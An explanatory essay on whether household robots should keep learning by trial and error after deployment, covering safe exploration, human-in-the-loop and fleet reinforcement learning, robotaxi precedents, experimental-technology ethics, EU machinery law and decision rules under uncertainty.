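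A robot that uses a SPiDR policy doesn't have to explore after delivery. But it will keep avoiding anything the simulators disagree about, even if it is harmless in the flat, and only real trials could reveal that it is harmless. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, can start from a cautious policy trained in simulation and do the remaining exploration on the real robot.

### Copying people

In *imitation learning*, people show the robot what to do, often by steering it remotely, and a neural network learns to produce similar actions in similar situations. The robot can learn to carry a cup of tea this way without having to spill any first.

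Most of the recent progress has come from doing this on a huge scale with *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces their rise to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model trained to generate robot actions directly. Physical Intelligence has since pretrained a model, π\*0.6, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and several kinds of robot.

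Demonstrations mostly show things going well, so they seldom show how to recover from a mistake. Suppose a task takes 200 decisions and the robot makes a mistake in 0.5% of them. If every mistake leads to a situation it cannot handle, it will fail in 63% of its attempts. If it could recover from nine mistakes out of ten, it would fail in about 10%. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) also write in *π\*0.6* that a robot trained only by imitation can at best match the demonstrations.

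A frozen imitation policy does not explore. It may still act differently in identical situations, because many of these models pick each movement at random from a range of plausible ones, but it learns nothing from its mistakes and so repeats them. Pretraining makes mistakes rarer in unfamiliar places, but Figure's pretrained robots still failed 44% of their trials in unfamiliar homes. To do better, a robot needs to practise on its own failures.

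### Practice with someone ready to take over

In the theorems about mentors, the learner usually decides when to ask for help, but in practice a person often watches the robot and decides when to take over.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that started with 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task. The robot then practised by itself while an operator stood ready to take control with a 3D mouse. Within 1 to 2.5 hours, robots learned to assemble parts of a computer and a car dashboard, and to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots that learned by imitation from the same amount of human data, and worked 1.8 times as fast.

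HIL-SERL does explore on the real machine, and its learning rule rewards the robot for varying its actions, so Luo and colleagues needed a low-level controller that was safe enough for random commands. During contact, the arm gives way like a spring, and the controller limits how far the target position can get ahead of the arm. If the spring's stiffness were 1,000 newtons per metre and the limit were 1 cm, the arm would push with about 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of milk. Limiting the force makes collisions much less dangerous, but it would not stop the robot from spilling boiling tea on somebody.

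Operators remain part of newer systems. *ReF-HIL* (2026) started each of its five tasks with 20 successful demonstrations, followed by practice with human corrections.

Amin and colleagues applied a similar idea to a large pretrained model. Their method, Recap, repeats these steps:

1. Robots attempt the task. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
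2. The program trains a second network to predict how many steps remain until the task is done.
3. It marks an action as good if it led to enough progress compared with that prediction. It marks every human correction as good.
4. It retrains the policy on good and bad actions together, with the marks as an extra input. At work, the robot receives the "good" mark and produces the kind of action that went with it.

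Each round of retraining starts again from the original pretrained model, which the researchers found useful for preventing the policy from drifting.

Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate in making espresso and folding varied laundry. The robots made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Practice could also correct a specific error. One policy often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down, but after two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

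Amin and colleagues describe their robot's exploration as largely greedy. The robot finds new solutions only through the randomness in its policy and through what operators show it. This is much less dangerous than optimistic exploration, but the robot may never find a better method that is very different from its current one.

### What an operator can and cannot prevent

An operator can stop a robot that is slowly reaching for the wrong cup, but fast movements are harder to stop in time. If the operator takes half a second to notice a problem and respond, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 50 cm first and can knock over a hot drink before the operator reacts.

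Learning from human takeovers also has drawbacks. Amin and colleagues point out that taking over disrupts the robot's work, that the quality of even experts' corrections varies, and that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. Recap still labels every correction as good, so the robot learns to imitate clumsy ones too.

Operators' attention is limited too. One person can watch one robot closely, but could easily miss the start of a fall while watching sixteen.

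The reward in these experiments does not make up for what operators miss. Recap gives every failed attempt the same penalty, and HIL-SERL gives every failure a reward of 0. Neither has a separate penalty for harm, so a robot that scalded someone would score the same as one that dropped a cup. The experiments are good evidence that practice makes robots more capable, but they do not measure how dangerous that practice would be in a flat.

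A more recent method keeps practice close to what the robot already does. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a small network that edits the movements proposed by a large, frozen model. Training penalises large edits, so the robot departs from the proposal mainly where it has learned to expect better results from another movement. The small network can learn on the robot itself, updating hundreds of times per second. It learned to plug in an Ethernet cable from 15 minutes of robot data, collected over two hours. Half of its final attempts were faster than the fastest human demonstration.

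Staying close to familiar behaviour reduces surprises, but its safety depends on what is nearby. Changing a movement by 2 cm is harmless when the robot is lining up a plug but could be serious when it is holding a cup beside someone's face.

### Fleets that pool their experience

A single robot seldom encounters rare problems, so researchers have begun to combine the experience of many robots. *SOP* (2026) describes a system in which a fleet sends data on its attempts and any human interventions to a central learner in the cloud.

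Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, built on that system with 16 two-armed robots from the Chinese company AgiBot. The robots restocked shelves, packed shoes, mixed cocktails, made juice and brewed Gongfu tea, which involved pouring hot water and sharing the tea between three cups. They shared one policy, and the central learner sent out a new version every 50 training steps. After three robots had practised making tea for four hours, the tea score had risen from 0.64 for imitation alone to 0.89.

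That score gives credit for individual steps, including half marks for a step done imperfectly or on a second try. A robot that got seven of eight steps right but failed the other on every run would score 0.875, so the reported average of 0.95 over all eight tasks doesn't mean that 95% of runs went perfectly.

A comparison method that relied on human corrections and successful attempts scored 0.73 on the four long tasks, while Wang and colleagues' method, which also learns from failures, scored 0.91. On the tea task, the comparison method did slightly worse than imitation alone. The researchers suggest that people's corrections vary too much and cover too few situations.

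*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 robots and no new human corrections once practice began. When a robot fails, the program takes up to three seconds of its camera images and joint positions from just before the attempt ended. It searches all the fleet's successful attempts for the most similar moments and trains the policy more often on what the successful robots did there. The robots never imitate a failed action. Across five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials on robots that had not taken part in the practice.

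People demonstrated the tasks and corrected the robots before this stage, and during it they still labeled the results and reset the equipment. The method also needs failures to learn from, and a success in a similar situation somewhere in the fleet. That works for packing phones, but if a failure injured someone, the robots could learn from it only after the injury.

The table brings together the main figures. "Takeovers" are occasions when a person controlled the robot during this stage of practice.

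| Source | Task | Practice on real robots | Takeovers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | assembly and other precise tasks | 1 to 2.5 hours per task | when needed | near-perfect success |
| Amin and colleagues | folding T-shirts and shorts | two rounds of 300 attempts | none | over 90% |
| Amin and colleagues | assembling boxes | two rounds of 960 attempts | in 360 attempts per round | about 90% for folding and labelling |
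| Physical Intelligence | plugging in an Ethernet cable | 15 minutes of data | optional | median attempt of 66 time steps, against 146 for people |
| Wang and colleagues | eight shop and kitchen tasks | about 60 robot-hours | when needed | average score of 0.95, against 0.76 for imitation |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | packing phones | 96 robots | none | 118 of 120, up from 95 |

Two failures in 120 attempts is excellent for packing phones, but a robot that carried 20 cups of tea a day with the same success rate would fail about once every three days.

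### Do commercial robots explore on the job?

Company documents describe both central retraining and learning on site. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in which customers upload their data, retrain a model on the company's computers and usually run it over the internet. Customers test the model on their robots and use its failures to decide what data to collect next. The robot does not learn between versions. Some customers had trouble with their network connections, which would be a safety problem if a robot lost its policy during a task. Figure's weekly updates also fit the central retraining pattern.

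AgiBot has put a learning robot on a working production line in a pilot with the manufacturer Longcheer Technology, according to The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025). *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics* (Payne, 2025) reports the company's claim that its robots can learn new skills on the factory floor within tens of minutes. KMJournal, citing China's state broadcaster, adds that they do so without central servers. The system is closely linked to HIL-SERL through Jianlan Luo, who led that research and whom I-Connect007's *AgiBot Achieves First Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning in Industrial Robotics* names as AgiBot's chief scientist.

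At least one company says it has let robots learn by trial and error at a customer's site, in a factory pilot. A factory can keep people away from the arm and give it a narrow task with cheap parts. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence still described its models as getting closer to learning directly on the job. Examples from a few companies don't show what the rest of the industry does, but they give no reason to think that robots already commonly explore in customers' homes.

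### Freezing the robot or letting it learn

People can test a frozen policy before its release, but showing that harm is rare takes many tests. If a robot completes 120 attempts without hurting anyone, the harm rate could still be as high as 2.5% per attempt, by the rule of three used earlier for BMW's plant. To show with 95% confidence that harm occurs less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers would need about 30,000 attempts in which no one is hurt.

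A fleet makes that possible. If 96 robots shared the work at three minutes per attempt, they would finish in about 16 hours, plus the time for resets. A company could do this before a monthly release, but not every 50 training steps, which is how often Wang and colleagues updated their robots. The tests would also have to include realistic people, or at least good dummies, because tests in an empty hall would provide little evidence about the danger to a woman in an armchair.

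Freezing a policy also preserves its faults. AAP's *AGIBOT Reaches 10,000 Units as Real-World Demand for Robots Accelerates* gives an idea of how large a fleet can become. Suppose 10,000 home robots each work three hours a day under a policy that injures someone once in 10,000 hours. The fleet would injure about three people a day until the company replaced the policy. A household that relied only on its own robot's record would need about nine years to see one injury. Pooling the fleet's records would expose the fault quickly, and one update could remove it from every home.

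An update can introduce the same fault just as quickly. The company could expect about 21 injuries in the first week if it sent the update to all 10,000 robots at once, and 0.2 if it started with 100. But with 100 robots working a total of 2,100 hours that week, it would have only about a 19% chance of discovering the fault. The company would need to record near misses, such as a cup that almost tipped over, and be able to restore the old policy immediately.

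Robots that learn separately don't all acquire the same fault overnight, unless the fault is in the learning program they share. But if its robots learned separately, the company would have thousands of changing policies to test.

On present evidence, freezing a home robot's policy between tested releases is better than letting it learn on the spot. The company can collect failures from the fleet, practise on them in simulators and test halls, and release each new version gradually. This is slower, and the robot may handle one household's odd kettle badly for weeks. There is much less reason to wait in a fenced factory cell, where a failed attempt only bends a part.

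## Deployment as an experiment on the people around the robot

Even a careful company that tests every release and tries it in a hundred homes before sending it to ten thousand won't know how often its robot seriously injures people. The first households to use the robot will supply most of that evidence and bear the risk of injury in the process.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter beforehand

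Suppose a robot causes serious injuries at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of working for *n* hours without causing one is e^(−λ*n*). Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

λ = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, a company needs 3 million hours without a serious injury before a regulator can be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million hours. A hundred robots would take about 3.4 years to log those hours if they ran day and night, and 27 years if they ran three hours a day. The target is not especially strict, because with one serious injury per million hours, 10,000 home robots working three hours a day would seriously injure about 11 people a year.

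A robot that meets the target can still fail the test. If its true injury rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without an injury. One injury raises the required total to about 4.7 million hours.

When a robot keeps learning, its past test record also becomes weaker evidence about its current behavior. If the company changes the policy every month, a hundred robots running nonstop collect 73,000 hours on each version. A month without injuries then shows only that the rate is below one injury in about 24,000 hours, a bound roughly 40 times too weak. To reach 3 million hours in a month, the company would need more than 4,000 robots. A fixed safety filter helps because hours from every version count as evidence about the filter, but only for the harms it guards against.

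Learning theory doesn't fill the gap. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) examines *probably approximately correct* learning, a theory used to prove that a learner will very probably reach a low error rate. The paper points out that such a proof does not limit how disastrous the rare errors are. A tea robot with a 1% error rate would mishandle a cup every five days, and the proof would be the same whether the robot dripped tea on the saucer or scalded the woman. The proof also assumes that training examples come from a fixed probability distribution. If the woman starts to lean on the robot once she trusts it, the robot faces situations that its training examples did not represent.

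### Why individual consent is too narrow

Introducing a new technology is a social experiment anyway, so van de Poel proposes running the experiment deliberately, in a way that produces useful lessons and respects ethical limits.

The best-known limit on medical experiments is informed consent, which Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed for engineering in a 1983 textbook. But the robot puts at risk the woman in the flat, her nurse, her grandson and the neighbour who meets it on the stairs, and a company would struggle to identify everyone like them. If it succeeded, each person would have a veto, however large the benefit to the others. If 20 people are each 95% likely to agree, independently of one another, the chance that all of them agree is only 36%. The company also can't tell them the injury rate, because it doesn't know what the rate is.

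Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests and exposure to risk. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous would again give each member a veto, while a majority vote may not count as consent.

These objections are weaker for home robots than for nuclear power, where a single accident can harm a whole region. The company knows which homes have its robots, so it can ask everyone who lives there for consent, including people who didn't pay for the robot. It should ask again before an update that lets the robot explore in a new way, since consent to the robot's current policy doesn't cover whatever it learns later. But asking the residents still leaves out other people the robot may affect, such as a neighbour who meets it on the stairs.

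### Sixteen conditions for an acceptable experiment

To find a broader standard, van de Poel went through the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the main US rules on research with human subjects. He sorted their requirements under four principles of medical ethics and adapted them to technology. Medical codes require benefits to outweigh risks, for example, but he requires only that it be reasonable to expect social benefits, because weighing benefits against risks takes knowledge that nobody has yet.

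Amigoni and Schiaffonati (2018), in *Ethics for robots as experimental technologies*, applied the resulting conditions to search-and-rescue robots. Schiaffonati's later paper goes through all sixteen:

| Principle | Condition | For rescue robots |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. Use other reasonable ways of learning the risks and benefits first | Test in laboratories and controlled settings |
| | 2. Monitor data and risks, and protect privacy | An operator watches constantly |
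| | 3. Be able and willing to change or stop the experiment | A large red button |
| | 4. Contain risks as far as is reasonable | Soft outer materials |
| | 5. Scale up deliberately | Begin in small buildings without victims |
| | 6. Stay flexible and avoid lock-in | Switching from wheeled to flying robots can be expensive |
| | 7. Do not undermine resilience | Victims cope with surprises less well than trained operators |
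| Doing good | 8. Have reason to expect social benefits | More lives saved, less danger for rescuers |
| | 9. Assign responsibilities clearly | Separate trained experimenters from subjects |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. Inform the subjects | Lights and sounds announce the robot |
| | 11. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies | May be easier than asking each victim |
| | 12. Give subjects influence over the experiment | Former victims help to plan it |
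| | 13. Let subjects withdraw | A conscious victim can refuse to be carried |
| Justice | 14. Exclude vulnerable people, protect them more or make sure they particularly benefit | The victims are vulnerable, but the robots are for them |
| | 15. Share hazards and benefits fairly | The robot may decide whom rescuers hear about first |
| | 16. Make harm reversible, or compensate for it | Payments similar to insurance |

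Some of these are weak substitutes for what the medical codes require. A trapped man can learn from a flashing light that a robot is coming, but not what might go wrong when it lifts him. For van de Poel, each condition is binding unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and experience may show that some need rewriting. This flexibility is sensible, but it would also let a company excuse almost any breach, so somebody outside the company should judge its reasons.

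Amigoni and Schiaffonati call the trials *explorative experiments*, meaning investigations that engineers carry out without a theory that could predict the result. The engineers put the robot into the building, find out what it can do there, and use what they learn to improve it, whereas a scientist running a controlled experiment chooses the conditions in advance and tests a hypothesis. Because the engineers are doing the exploring, the robot's policy may be frozen throughout.

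One of Schiaffonati's examples is a robot that must get from A to B past obstacles its designers did not model. The designers can hardly predict what it will do at a round obstacle, because errors in sensing, deciding and moving all affect the result. Another is a trial in an older person's home, where the aim is to get the robot working properly for that person rather than to test a general theory.

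The designers of a robot usually run these experiments themselves. Schiaffonati attributes this to the machines' complexity, and it probably speeds up improvements. But designers have a reason to judge a near miss leniently, so someone else should see the records.

### What the conditions demand of an exploring robot

The company can contain the risk most easily by separating exploration from ordinary use. The robot could try new grips on a cup of cold water while the woman is out, and carry boiling tea only with a grip that has passed its tests. But it would then learn nothing about how she reaches for the cup, which may be the most dangerous part of the job.

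The rule of three shows how slow careful scaling is. After *n* hours without a serious injury, the highest plausible injury rate is about 3/*n* per hour, so the expected number of serious injuries in a next stage of *m* hours could be as high as 3*m*/*n*. If the company wants to keep that number at or below one, *m* can be at most a third of *n*. Going from 3,000 injury-free hours to 3 million would then take about 24 stages, or two years at a month each. A limit of 0.1 would require about 211 stages. These figures assume that nobody is seriously injured and the robots' policy never changes.

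An emergency stop that cuts the power may be enough for a robot on wheels, but on a two-legged robot it has to trigger a controlled manoeuvre. The company must also be willing to stop exploration across the whole fleet, which is more likely if it has announced in advance which injuries or near misses would make it stop. Stopping further depends on having avoided lock-in, since a care home that has let its night staff go can't switch off its robots at short notice.

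Withdrawal has a similar problem. The woman can send the robot back only if somebody else can bring her tea, so a right to withdraw means little unless the care service keeps a human carer available. She should also be able to keep the robot but refuse the exploration, which the company could arrange by freezing the policy in her flat. The neighbour can withdraw only by avoiding the stairs, so the robot should stick to tested behaviour there.

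Reversibility is the hardest condition to meet, because updating the robot's software can't undo a burn. Moldovan and Abbeel's rule requires the robot to be able to return to its starting point after exploring, but it does not require the people nearby to be unharmed. A suitable rule for homes would let the robot explore only where somebody could put right the worst plausible result, such as spilled water or a badly folded towel. The robot would have to learn elsewhere how to handle hot drinks, climb stairs and lift people. Van de Poel accepts compensation only as a fallback where harm can't be reversed, so offering to pay for burns would not make it acceptable to experiment with boiling tea.

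### The precedent of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the closest precedent, because companies have run them among strangers in growing numbers for several years. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other cities. The company reports that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

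That is strong evidence about injuries, but deaths are rarer. US road crashes kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better, and Waymo had driven about half that distance after five years. Expansion also exposed new faults. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had repeatedly and illegally passed stopped school buses, in some cases after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall in December.

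Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was expanding quickly in 2023. That August, a state commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, despite objections from city officials. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, dragging her about six metres. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide that week, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxis in December 2024.

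Pulling over after a crash is normally cautious, so the injury shows how a backup policy can cause harm when a machine misjudges its situation. The case also supports several of the sixteen conditions. A public authority could stop the experiment and did so within about three weeks, but the authority's monitoring depended on what the company disclosed, and the pedestrian had never agreed to take part. Waymo and Cruise also used different technology, so their different outcomes don't prove that slower growth made Waymo safer.

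Home robots will be harder to monitor than autonomous vehicles. A crash in the street usually has witnesses, but a near miss in a flat may be seen by no one, or only by an owner who may not report it for fear of losing the robot. According to Koetsier, Erikk Cass of iMerit thinks humanoids are about a decade behind autonomous vehicles in the infrastructure for collecting failures and learning from them.

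### Precaution, anticipation and early release

Some people would bar exploring robots from homes until their makers can show that they are safe. The best argument for this *precaution* is that waiting usually leaves the choice open. Society can still release a robot next year, but it may not be able to reverse an injury or rehire a night shift. The same reasoning would lead a robot in the Heaven or Hell problem to stay in the corridor instead of choosing one of the two doors.

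Schiaffonati objects that precaution could stop any technology whose effects are uncertain. The rule of three strengthens this objection, because a company that has to prove a very low injury rate before release may be able to collect enough hours only by releasing the robot. Strict precaution would then amount to a ban. It is much easier to defend a narrower rule that robots should not explore around people who can't move out of the way until the robots have a long record around people who can.

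Others try to predict a technology's effects early, an approach called *anticipation*. This takes few resources and hurts nobody. Many effects come as a surprise only because nobody asked the right person. A designer who spent a week in a care home, for example, would probably notice that residents lean on whatever is nearest. But van de Poel cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's argument that trying to anticipate and prevent risks often weakens the ability to cope with unexpected ones. Amigoni and Schiaffonati propose pairing anticipation with exploration, which seems right, because a robot still needs monitoring after deployment even if its designer has studied the care home.

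The case for early release is that waiting also harms people. Someone who falls at home may lie on the floor all night because nobody is there to help. The Helsinki Declaration lets doctors offer an unproven but promising treatment when no effective one exists. Van de Poel lists that rule in his survey of the medical codes, but none of his sixteen conditions corresponds to it. This looks like an omission, because a person with no other help could reasonably accept a risk that someone with help would refuse.

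However, her need for help justifies the risk to her, not the risk to the neighbour. It is also a better argument for releasing a frozen robot than an exploring one. If a frozen robot can already fetch help after a fall, only the further improvement from exploration can justify exploring.

### Who is responsible for what a robot has learned

Suppose the tea robot learns that passing the cup over the woman's lap saves two seconds, and one day it scalds her. Nobody programmed it to take that route. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that such cases create a *responsibility gap*. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they control, and that programmers, manufacturers and users don't fully control the results of a learning robot's actions because they can't predict what it will do. By this argument, nobody is responsible for the scald.

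Marino and Tamburrini accept that nobody can fully predict a learning robot, but they reject the conclusion that nobody can be held responsible for the harm it causes. Control matters for moral blame, they argue, but the law has long made people liable for harm they did not control. Parents can be liable for damage caused by their children, pet owners for damage caused by their animals, and factory owners for damage caused by their workers. Under an old legal maxim, *ubi commoda, ibi incommoda*, whoever enjoys the benefits of something should also bear its burdens. By that principle, a manufacturer's expected profit from a robot is enough to make it liable. The remaining questions are which harms society will tolerate and how to divide the compensation.

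This is convincing about compensation, but Matthias's argument seems too generous about blame because it focuses on control over the robot's specific route. Nobody at the company chose the route over the woman's lap, but somebody chose to let the robot try new routes while carrying boiling tea, and somebody set its safety budget.

Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008) argue in *Learning robots interacting with humans* that prediction is limited because any successful learner needs background assumptions, and these remain conjectures. Manufacturers could at least write these assumptions down. A court could then ask whether it was reasonable for a company to assume, for example, that residents stay seated while the robot pours.

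Responsibility also includes setting the rules before anyone gets hurt. Marino and Tamburrini want engineers and their professional bodies to assess the risks, but they want wider groups to help decide whom the robots should benefit and who should have access to them. European liability law is already moving in the direction they described. Under Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it was defective.

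### European law and the missing standards

The EU's new Machinery Regulation will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists the products that an independent body must assess, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions.

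A safety filter that refines itself with new data would probably fall into this category. A robot whose policy keeps learning behind a fixed filter is a less clear case, because the part that ensures safety doesn't change. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep their filters fixed, which also makes the filters easier to test.

CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a guide from a trade association for farm machinery, explains that manufacturers of self-evolving machines must also consider in their risk assessment how the machine will behave after it goes on the market, including where it will move and what tasks it will do. The machine must store data whenever its safety software makes a decision, which would help to establish why the robot scalded someone. The risk assessment is harder, because the manufacturer has to judge policies the robot hasn't learned yet.

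In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed most of the direct requirements that the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, placed on machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, which would give legal force to part of van de Poel's second condition. EUROGIP notes that the change is meant to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

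The amendment also changed the rules for testing high-risk AI in real-world conditions before sale. Article 60 of the AI Act now covers some additional products, but machinery comes under a new Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to allow such tests. A state that wants to allow them must adopt a framework with detailed requirements and notify the Commission before using it. A care home in one country might therefore be able to host a trial that would not be allowed in a neighbouring country.

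For the products it covers, Article 60 generally requires testers to obtain informed consent, let people withdraw and protect those who are vulnerable because of age or disability. These safeguards resemble several of the sixteen conditions, but they apply to tests before sale, while the experiment with an exploring robot continues after it is sold.

Technical standards are meant to turn general legal duties into specific requirements. The existing international standard for personal care robots dates from 2014. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. It addresses the conditions for physical contact between robots and people. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee's criticism that the draft covers hazards and risk assessment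 but has no limits, test methods or means of enforcement. Governments normally handle enforcement, but without limits or test methods, two manufacturers could follow the same standard and sell robots with very different risks.

A separate ISO draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers machines that may fall over without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and refers readers to the service-robot standard for homes. Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, gives a start date of July 2025 and a three-year timeline in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the standard should be ready around July 2028. Koetsier expects humanoids to start leaving their safety cages by about April 2028.

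Research has not filled the gap either. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most dealt with physical safety, with less attention to standards and social effects. A two-legged tea robot could reach the woman's flat before the new AI requirements apply, and the standard specific to its balance would not cover her home even when finished.

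## Reasoning about outcomes by conditional scenarios

A regulator deciding whether robots may explore in people's homes cannot look up how often they will injure someone, but can still work out what would happen if certain things were true. Suppose the tea robot fails to notice the woman on one approach in 1,000, and approaches her 20 times a day. It will then fail to notice her about once every seven weeks. A *conditional scenario* like this one states what follows from a condition without claiming that the condition holds.

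To reason this way, people fix a set of conditions, work out what each available choice would lead to, and then repeat this under other conditions. The conditions have to stay the same across choices, because a company that compared an exploring robot among agile residents with a frozen robot among frail ones would learn very little about exploration. The conditions also shouldn't depend on the choice. The choice of robot doesn't affect whether a floor is slippery, but it may affect whether residents lean on the robot, so leaning belongs among the results.

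A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a conditional scenario is a claim about what would happen if some condition held. If robots injure 500 people next year, a forecast of 50 injuries is wrong, but a claim that there would be 50 injuries if residents stayed seated is not wrong if the residents got up. Conditional scenarios are therefore harder to refute than forecasts, and anyone who bases a decision on a conditional scenario should explain why its condition is worth considering.

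"Conditional scenario analysis" can refer to several techniques. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) defines scenario analysis broadly, as assessing the impact of a few distinct scenarios to learn how the future might evolve under defined conditions. Econometricians often mean something narrower. For example, *Taking the Highway or the Green Road?* (2025) forecasts temperatures given a fixed path of greenhouse gas emissions, and *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (2026) similarly forecasts company accounts given a fixed path of revenue. Lumivero's *Scenario Analysis*, the manual for a risk program, describes working backwards from a chosen result, such as a heavy loss, to find which inputs were unusual in the simulation runs that reached it.

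### Adding up harm when the probabilities are known

If the scenarios don't overlap and together cover everything that could happen, the total expected harm is

E[*H*] = Σ_*s* *P*(*s*) × E[*H* | *s*]

where *P*(*s*) is the probability of scenario *s* and E[*H* | *s*] is the harm to expect if it occurs.

Developers of automated vehicles use this reasoning in *scenario-based testing*. Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary driving, so testers stage them in a simulator or on a track rather than wait for them to occur. They use traffic records to estimate how often each situation arises, then measure how often the car handles it badly.

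With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Situation | Encounters per million miles | Chance of injury per encounter | Injuries per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in sharply | 500 | 0.02% | 0.10 |
| An object lies in the lane | 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 20 | 1% | 0.20 |
| All three | | | 0.35 |

The pedestrian encounter is the rarest of the three but accounts for more than half of the injuries. Testers could stage it 300 times with a dummy in a few weeks, whereas a car would have to drive about 15 million miles to meet 300 such pedestrians by chance.

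The total includes only the situations on the list. If nobody thought of stopped school buses, which Waymo's cars repeatedly passed in Austin, the calculation adds no harm for them. The frequencies can also change once the cars are common, for example if pedestrians learn that driverless cars always brake and start stepping into the road more often.

Home robots have a more basic problem, because nobody has decades of records on how often a grandchild crawls behind a robot carrying a kettle. A manufacturer can stage that situation and measure E[*H* | *s*], but it would have to guess the situation's probability, *P*(*s*).

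### Three rules for choosing without probabilities

Suppose a company can wait, release a frozen robot, or release an exploring one. The robots' mistakes are mostly spills and breakages in a *forgiving* world, but the same mistakes often injure people in a *fragile* one. The table gives each choice an invented payoff, the benefit minus the harm for the whole fleet. *Decision regret* is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the world the company is actually in.

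| Choice | Forgiving world | Fragile world | Worst payoff | Largest decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Release the frozen robot | 4 | −2 | −2 | 6 |
| Release the exploring robot | 10 | −20 | −20 | 20 |

If *p* is the probability of the fragile world, the frozen robot's expected payoff is 4 − 6*p* and the exploring robot's is 10 − 30*p*. Exploring is best if *p* is below 25%, the frozen robot is best between 25% and about 67%, and waiting is best above that. The company doesn't need to know *p* exactly to use these thresholds. If one adviser says 30% and another says 60%, their disagreement doesn't affect the choice, because the frozen robot is best at either figure. If they say 10% and 40%, the disagreement matters because exploring is best at the lower figure and the frozen robot at the higher one.

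A company with no idea of *p* could choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most that option could fall short of the best payoff in either world. The best payoff is 10 in the forgiving world and 0 in the fragile one. Waiting could fall short by 10 points and exploring by 20. The frozen robot would fall short by 6 points in the forgiving world and 2 in the fragile one, so its worst-case regret is 6 and the company would choose it.

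A company that cared only about the worst case would wait, since no other choice guarantees a payoff of at least 0.

Each of these rules has a weakness. A threshold is useful only if people can tell which side of it they are on. The regret rule can give a different result when somebody adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose an engineer proposes a reckless robot with a payoff of 30 in the forgiving world and −1,000 in the fragile one. The best forgiving payoff is now 30, so the frozen robot's largest regret rises from 6 to 26, while the exploring robot's stays at 20. The rule now selects the exploring robot instead of the frozen one.

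The result of the worst-case rule depends heavily on which worlds are in the table, so whoever draws up the table can decide the result in advance. Waiting scores 0 in both worlds only because the table assumes that people manage well enough without a robot. Suppose a third world, in which many older people live alone and lie on the floor for hours after a fall, where waiting scores −5 and the frozen robot scores 3. The frozen robot then has the better worst case, −2 against −5.

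I would not expect any of the rules to settle a dispute about robots alone, but they do show what the dispute is about.

### Plans that survive a wrong estimate

*Robust decision making* starts from a proposed plan instead of a probability. Analysts simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. They aim for a plan that does reasonably well even if the best available estimate is wrong.

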